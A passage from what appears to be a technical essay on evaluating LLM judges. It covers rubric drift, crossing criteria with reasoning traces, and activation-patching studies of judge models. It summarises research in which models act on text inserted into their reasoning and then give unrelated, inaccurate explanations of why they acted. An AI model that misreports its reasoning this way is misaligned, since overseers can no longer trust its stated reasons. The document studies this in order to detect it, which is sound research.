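If a judge fills gaps in its rubric, a small edit to the rubric can change how it fills them. *When Rubrics Backfire* describes one form of this, which it calls rubric-induced preference drift. A developer makes a natural-looking edit that seems to preserve the criteria, and the judge still performs well on the benchmark used to check the edit, but its preferences in another domain shift in a consistent direction. Across several datasets and models, such edits reduced accuracy in that other domain by up to 27.9%. The shift also carried over into the behaviour of models trained on the judge's preferences.

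The 27.9% is a maximum, so typical edits may do much less damage. But the finding shows why a paraphrase test on familiar cases isn't enough. Suppose the pharmacist changes "states the dose limit" to "states the dose limit as an exact number" and tests the new wording on questions about adults. The verdicts might not change, but on questions about children, where the limit depends on weight, the judge might start rejecting correct replies that explain how to calculate it. She would find this only by testing the edit on the kinds of questions the hospital will use the rubric for.

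### Criteria that change during grading

Criteria drift shows that people also discover gaps in their own criteria by grading. Shankar and colleagues observed that some participants added a criterion when they saw a new kind of bad output, while others changed the meaning of an existing one. Two participants wanted the names the system extracted to be proper nouns. At first they failed any output that included something else, but after seeing more outputs they decided it was enough for most of the names to be proper nouns. A participant who was unsure how to treat names from hashtags said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

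A rubric written beforehand will leave out some of what people want, so on one view criteria drift defeats the purpose of fixing criteria in advance. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* reports that language models also base new criteria on the outputs in front of them. But it found that some themes in people's criteria became less common once they reviewed outputs, possibly because concrete examples narrowed their attention. For example, a pharmacist who reads fifty replies with the right dose might stop thinking about alcohol warnings, and a list written before she started would remind her to check for them.

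On the other view, drift calls for rounds of revision, with the criteria frozen within each round. Later studies of grading tools fit this view fairly well. In *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), one participant scoring medical cases with a tool called Attune already had a criterion for blood loss. During spot checks, the participant noticed that blood loss is more dangerous for children and added a criterion for age. Participants made only a few such additions, and they treated the criteria they had checked as settled reference points for later changes. In *iRULER* (2026), applying a rubric to real writing samples helped people notice logical flaws in it and sharpen the descriptions of its levels. Neither finding shows that the criteria would stay settled over months of use.

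Rounds protect a judgment from changes to the rubric's text, but they don't stop a grader from reading the same text differently. The wording of the criterion about proper nouns could have stayed the same while its meaning changed from "all" to "most". To freeze more of the standard, the pharmacist could store decided cases with the rubric, such as "One every six hours" marked as a pass. He et al. point out that courts similarly use precedent to limit how freely later judges can interpret a law. Decided cases also need interpretation, because a judge has to decide which of them a new reply resembles, but they can settle many questions that a definition leaves open.

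The results of a round also don't last indefinitely. *PromptOps* (2026) describes judge drift, in which a fixed judge gradually stops agreeing with the people whose standards it is meant to apply. This can happen when the cases or the policy change. If the hospital began to receive questions about children's syrup, a rubric that required "the maximum number of tablets in a day" would fail correct replies that gave the limit in millilitres. The pharmacist would have to start another round, even though the rubric had worked well for every question she had tested.

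## Intervening on the reasoning and inside the network

A criterion swap can't show whether a criterion affects the verdict directly or through the reasoning trace. A judge that uses its trace to work out a verdict from the criterion can give the same verdicts on the same inputs as a judge that reaches the verdict first and then writes a trace to match. The difference matters if the pharmacist reads traces to find out why a reply passed, because an error in the second judge's trace may be unrelated to an error in its verdict.

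To separate the two routes, a tester has to change the trace, or the model's internal state, while leaving the prompt alone.

### Crossing criteria with traces

One way to separate a judge's criteria from its reasoning is to pair each criterion with the reasoning trace that the judge wrote under the opposite criterion. This design is a proposal, and the closest published experiments vary hints or intermediate results instead of criteria.

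The tester starts with replies for which the ordinary swap works. Under criterion $c_1$, the better reply is the one that states the dose limit, and under $c_2$ it is the one that omits it. The judge writes trace $z_1$ under $c_1$ and trace $z_2$ under $c_2$. The tester cuts off each trace before the judge names a winner, places each trace after each criterion in turn, and has the judge write only the verdict.

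| Criterion | Trace | Verdict if it follows the trace | Verdict if it follows the criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $c_1$ | $z_1$ | A | A |
| $c_1$ | $z_2$ | B | A |
| $c_2$ | $z_1$ | A | B |
| $c_2$ | $z_2$ | B | B |

Only the two middle rows distinguish the routes. If the verdict follows the trace in those rows, the criterion acts mainly through the written reasoning, but if it follows the criterion, the judge is bypassing that reasoning. The same reply may also win both rows, in which case the verdict follows neither. If B won both, for example, the judge might be defaulting to a preference for warm replies whenever its instructions and reasoning conflict.

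Most judges would probably give mixed results, so it is better to compare probabilities. Let $P_{ij}$ be the probability of verdict A under criterion $i$ and trace $j$. Then

$$\text{direct effect} = P_{11} - P_{21}, \qquad \text{effect through the trace} = P_{11} - P_{12}$$

Suppose that $P_{11}$ is 0.95, $P_{21}$ is 0.85, $P_{12}$ is 0.20 and $P_{22}$ is 0.05. The direct effect is 0.10 and the effect through the trace is 0.75, so this judge relies mostly on the trace. The two effects add up to 0.85 rather than the total effect of 0.90, because the influence of a trace can depend on which criterion precedes it.

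A trace often restates its criterion, for instance by opening with "I need to check for the dose limit". The verdict might then depend on that restatement rather than on the analysis after it. Repeating the test with such sentences removed would help distinguish the two possibilities.

The main objection to this design is that mismatched pairs are unnatural. A judge told to prefer replies without a dose limit would hardly ever write a trace that favors replies with one, so it may detect the conflict and behave as it never would in ordinary use. The tester can measure the probability the judge assigns to each trace under the other criterion and keep the most probable traces. Pairing a criterion with a trace written for a paraphrase of that criterion would show whether the splice itself affects the verdict. The tester could also let the judge continue reasoning and count how often it mentions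 the conflict. These checks weaken the objection but can't eliminate it.

### Whether traces drive answers

Two papers from 2023 began much of this research, though neither was about judges. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues biased prompts towards particular answers and found that the models' reasoning didn't mention the bias. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues corrupted the models' reasoning and found that the models sometimes still gave the same answer.

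Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, inserted text into the reasoning of three open models. Each of their 50 questions asked for a list, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, and had one item that nearly every ordinary answer included, in this case Einstein. The inserted text told the model to avoid that item. It gave either an extreme reason (hatred of humans) or a plausible one (pseudoscientific groups had co-opted Einstein's name). The researchers sampled 100 answers to each question in each condition, then asked the model why it had left the item out. The results in per cent were:

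| Model | Item listed, no insertion | Item listed, extreme reason | Item listed, plausible reason | Admitted extreme reason | Admitted plausible reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7 | 26.4 | 43.6 | 5.1 | 35.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8 | 8.1 | 7.1 | 17.9 | 70.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6 | 7.8 | 13.9 | 1.0 | 14.2 |

The inserted text clearly changed the answers, but it also named the item to leave out, much like writing "choose B" in a judge's trace. The experiment therefore shows that models act on conclusions in their reasoning, but gives less evidence about whether they depend on the steps leading to them. Also, nothing in the prompt conflicted with the inserted text, whereas in the crossed design the trace conflicts with the criterion.

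When asked to explain themselves, the models usually gave an unrelated reason, such as wanting a diversity of fields. Some of the admission rates may be too low. Hao and colleagues say they asked the follow-up question only when the item was missing, but they report asking it 30,000 times, which is the total number of insertions. If they asked about every list, some questions were about an item the model had included. After a plausible reason, DeepSeek-R1 left the item out of only 56.4% of its lists, so it could have admitted the influence in up to 63% of those cases. The same correction raises its rate for extreme reasons only from 5.1% to 6.9%, so the finding about extreme reasons holds.

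A small case study in the same paper is relevant to the objection about mismatched traces. The researchers placed the same hint in three locations. When it was in the user's prompt, the model attributed it to the user. When it was in the system prompt, the model described it as something in the assistant's reasoning. The model wrote "I should avoid Lincoln", as if the idea were its own, only when the hint was inside its reasoning. A judge might likewise treat a spliced trace as its own, though it could react differently when the trace contradicts its prompt.

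Zaman and Srivastava had already replied to the earlier work in December 2025, arguing that a trace can be faithful without naming a hint. They first reproduced the usual finding. When a hint changed a model's answer, the trace failed to mention it at least 80% of the time in all three small models they tested. That figure is rough because the model they used to detect mentions had a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%. When they sampled 16 traces, the chance that at least one mentioned a hint attributed to a Stanford professor was nearly 90% for Gemma-3-4B and below 50% for the other two models. Sampling more traces made little difference when the hint was in metadata or in marks beside the answers.

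Their mediation analysis is essentially the crossed design with a hint in place of a criterion. If $x_h$ is the prompt with the hint, $z_h$ the trace written under it, and $p$ the probability of the hinted answer, the two effects are

$$\text{direct} = \mathbb{E}\big[p(x_h, z) - p(x, z)\big], \qquad \text{through the trace} = \mathbb{E}\big[p(x, z_h) - p(x, z)\big]$$

The professor's hint had a positive effect through the trace for all three small models on all three sets of questions, even though the traces never mentioned the hint. Metadata hints acted mostly directly, while marks beside the answers acted mostly through the trace. In Qwen-3-32B, a larger reasoning model, the trace counteracted the metadata hint.

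These results are good evidence that a trace can carry an influence it doesn't mention, but weaker evidence against rationalisation. A model could pick the hinted answer at once, write reasons for it and end the trace with that answer. Moving this trace to the prompt without the hint would still raise the answer's probability, because the model could copy the conclusion. The crossed design therefore has to cut traces off before they state a winner.

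*Breaking the Chain* (2026) comes closer to grading. It tests whether models' final answers depend on intermediate structures, including completed rubrics, and finds that current models don't reliably base their answers on them. The dependence was clearest on RiceChem, a grading task in which the rubric items directly determine the grade, and weaker on tasks that the model could solve from the input alone. Judges that override a swapped reference when they can already answer the question without it show a similar pattern. A judge that already strongly favors one of the two painkiller replies might likewise complete the pharmacist's rubric and then give a verdict that doesn't depend on it.

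*Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) kept the facts of a legal case fixed and swapped the article that the model had to apply, for example the right to private life for the ban on torture. It also checked whether the model settled on a decision before naming the article. The model named the article first in every case observed, but models typically restate the article in their opening sentence, so this is weak evidence that the article guided the reasoning. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) asked judges for a verdict without any reasoning. On difficult comparisons, weaker judges often became much less consistent, while a few of the strongest, such as DeepSeek-V3, stayed stable or improved slightly.

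### Patching and reading activations

Even when a judge writes no trace, something inside the model has to carry the criterion's influence from the prompt to the verdict. A language model is a stack of layers. At each token's position, it keeps a long list of numbers, called activations, which every layer updates. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information from earlier positions to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. The activations at the final position determine the next token, such as a rating of 4.

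Activation patching replaces some of these numbers with numbers from another run. The researcher runs a judge on a good summary and saves its activations, then runs it on the same summary with an error. During the second run, the researcher overwrites the activations at one layer and position with the saved ones and lets the remaining layers continue. If $X$ is the expected rating, the effect is

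$$\text{effect} = \frac{X_{\text{patched}} - X_{\text{corrupt}}}{X_{\text{clean}} - X_{\text{corrupt}}}$$

Suppose the good summary gets a 4, the one with the error gets a 2, and the patch raises the 2 to 3.5. The effect is 0.75, so that location carries much of the information that lowered the rating.

The logit lens reads a model's activations without changing them. It applies the model's final output step to the activations at an earlier layer to show which rating the model would give if it stopped there. However, an earlier layer may hold the rating in a form that this step can't decode, so the lens can make the decision seem to happen later than it does.

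### Errors traced through two judges

Vasava and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Scores*, used both methods on Themis, a judge built on Llama-3-8B, and the 7-billion-parameter version of Prometheus 2, built on Mistral-7B. Both judges have 32 layers. GPT-4o inserted one error into each news summary, of one of eight types, such as misspellings, wrong tenses, swapped names and reversed meanings. For each type, the researchers took 200 pairs, each made up of a summary with and without the error, and kept those in which the error changed the rating.

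In both judges, the first few MLPs respond to the error at the word where it occurs. Below layer 15, attention compares that word with other text and carries the result to the final position. In Themis, this transfer is concentrated in layers 13 to 15. Individual attention heads, the units that make up attention, matter most in layers 10 and 11, which contain 30.2% of the heads whose removal had a clear effect. Above layer 15, the MLPs turn the result into a rating. The rating is first clearly readable with the lens at layer 26 in Themis and layer 25 in Prometheus. It became readable at the same layers on a second set of news summaries, though the transfer in Prometheus was spread over more layers.

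To see what judge training adds, Vasava and Jiang ran the same tests on Llama-3-8B without that training. It already carried errors to the final position in a similar way, and its rating became readable at layer 28. Training Themis as a judge made the rating readable two layers earlier. It also made the two stages more distinct: the early MLPs' average effect at the final position fell from 0.056 to 0.010, while the later MLPs' effect barely changed (0.131 and 0.125). Training therefore seems to have adjusted an existing process.

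This study doesn't locate a separate representation of the criteria, because the researchers varied the errors in the summary rather than the criterion in the prompt. Their finding that the judges handle different "criteria" differently means that errors of readability and errors of fact produce different attention patterns. Those patterns could come from the errors themselves, since a wrong preposition must be compared with the next few words and a wrong name with the article. The prompt also asks for only a number, so the results don't show how written reasoning would affect the rating. And because the researchers dropped pairs whose rating didn't change, the results cover only cases where the judge noticed the error.

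The layer where the lens can read a verdict also may not be the layer where the verdict is determined. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) patched 41 judges. A patch could first reverse a comparison at a median depth of 58% of the way through the network, but the lens could first read the verdict at a median depth of 91%. When judges scored a single answer against a rubric, as Themis does, the decision formed in the last tenth of the network.

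### Probing criteria inside judges

*Inside the Scorer* (2026) tests criteria more directly, using 25 base models that score essays on six qualities, including grammar, vocabulary and cohesion. For each quality, the study identifies a direction, which is a pattern of changes to the activations. It then adds a direction while the model scores an essay that is weak on one of the qualities, a technique called steering. For five of the six qualities, adding the matching direction raised the score by 0.168 to 0.359 points. But on average, the matching direction raised scores by only 0.0074 points more than a mismatched one. Adding the grammar direction raised the score of an essay with poor cohesion about as much as adding the cohesion direction did.

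This looks like a halo effect inside the network, in which the models mostly represent how good an essay is overall. But these are base models, and training them as judges might separate the qualities better. The test also concerns qualities of the essay, which the models may represent differently from a criterion's instructions.

Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, also find evidence of a general signal. In five open models, judgments of grammar, similarity, sentiment and other properties relied on overlapping components in the middle and later layers. The researchers copied those components' activations from a prompt that led to a top rating into a yes-or-no prompt that would normally produce a negative answer. Qwen2.5-7B changed to the positive answer in at least 99% of pairs on four of the five tasks. Gemma-3-27B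 did so in 96.8% of pairs on sentence similarity, but in no more than 5.3% on any other task. The researchers attribute such failures to the later components that turn the signal into a particular output format. These experiments change the criterion and the task together, so they don't show what happens when two criteria apply to the same text.

Influences that no criterion mentions may have more distinct representations. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined biases caused by cues such as a note that most reviewers disliked an answer. Adding a bias's direction to the judge's activations for an ordinary answer lowered the score, and subtracting it from the activations for a biased answer largely restored the score. The matching direction had 2 to 2.5 times the effect of a direction for a different bias. These directions were much more specific than those for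 the essay qualities, although the models and measures differ. Xu and colleagues claim only that the directions are sufficient to move scores, not that judges normally rely on them.

Mukherjee and Sitaram similarly distinguish three claims: that researchers can decode information from a judge's activations, that changing those activations changes the verdict, and that the judge used the information to reach its verdict. On a test in which the better-looking answer is the worse one, 50 judges agreed with people only 45.6% of the time. A small classifier trained on the same judges' activations reached 84.6%, or 68.6% after the researchers removed the influence of length and other surface features. The better answer was therefore partly decodable even when the verdict was wrong. Mukherjee and Sitaram establish the first two claims but leave the third open. Likewise, finding the pharmacist's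 criterion in a judge's activations wouldn't show that the judge applied it.

### Patching the criterion

The next step would be to patch the criterion's activations while keeping the replies the same. The tester would run a judge on replies A and B with the criterion "prefer the reply that omits the dose limit" and save the activations at the criterion's tokens. The tester would then run the judge on the same replies with "prefer the reply that states the dose limit", overwriting the activations at the criterion's tokens, at one layer, with the saved ones. The two criteria need the same number of tokens so that their positions line up.

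Let $m$ be the log-probability of verdict A minus that of verdict B. The effect of patching at layer $\ell$ is

$$E_\ell = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{states}}}{m_{\text{omits}} - m_{\text{states}}}$$

If $m$ is 2 under "states", −2 under "omits" and −1 after the patch, the effect is 0.75 and the verdict changes from A to B. The measure makes sense only when an ordinary swap reverses the verdict, because otherwise the denominator may be close to zero.

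Patching before the first layer is the same as changing the text, so its effect is 1 by construction. Patching after the last layer has no effect because no layers remain to use those positions. The layers in between are informative. If a patch at layer 12 still reverses the verdict, the judge must get the decisive information from the criterion's position after that layer. If the effect disappears at layer 16, the information has already moved elsewhere, and the tester can look for it at the replies' tokens or the final position.

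The criterion should come before the replies in the prompt, as it does in the Themis prompt that Vasava and Jiang used. In models of this kind, information moves only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the replies can't affect the activations at the criterion's tokens. This guarantees a form of prior fixing inside the network, but the judge may still apply the criterion differently to different replies.

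A reversed verdict wouldn't by itself show that the judge represents the criterion separately. A patch from a paraphrase of "states the dose limit" should leave the verdict unchanged, and a patch from a differently worded version of "omits the dose limit" should still reverse it. The judge's scores for an alcohol warning and for plain wording should stay the same. If patching the same small part of the activations gave these results on many pairs of replies, that part would work much like a criterion that someone could edit. If the patch moved every score together, it would probably be changing a general signal of quality, like the one in *Inside the Scorer*.

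The same method could be combined with the crossed design. If the tester holds a written trace fixed and patches the criterion, any change in the verdict must come through the direct route. If the judge writes a new trace after the patch, the change includes the effects of both routes. However, patching mixes two runs into a state that no ordinary prompt would produce, so the objection to mismatched traces applies here too. The method also requires access to activations, so the hospital could test an open judge such as Themis, but only the developer could test most commercial judges.
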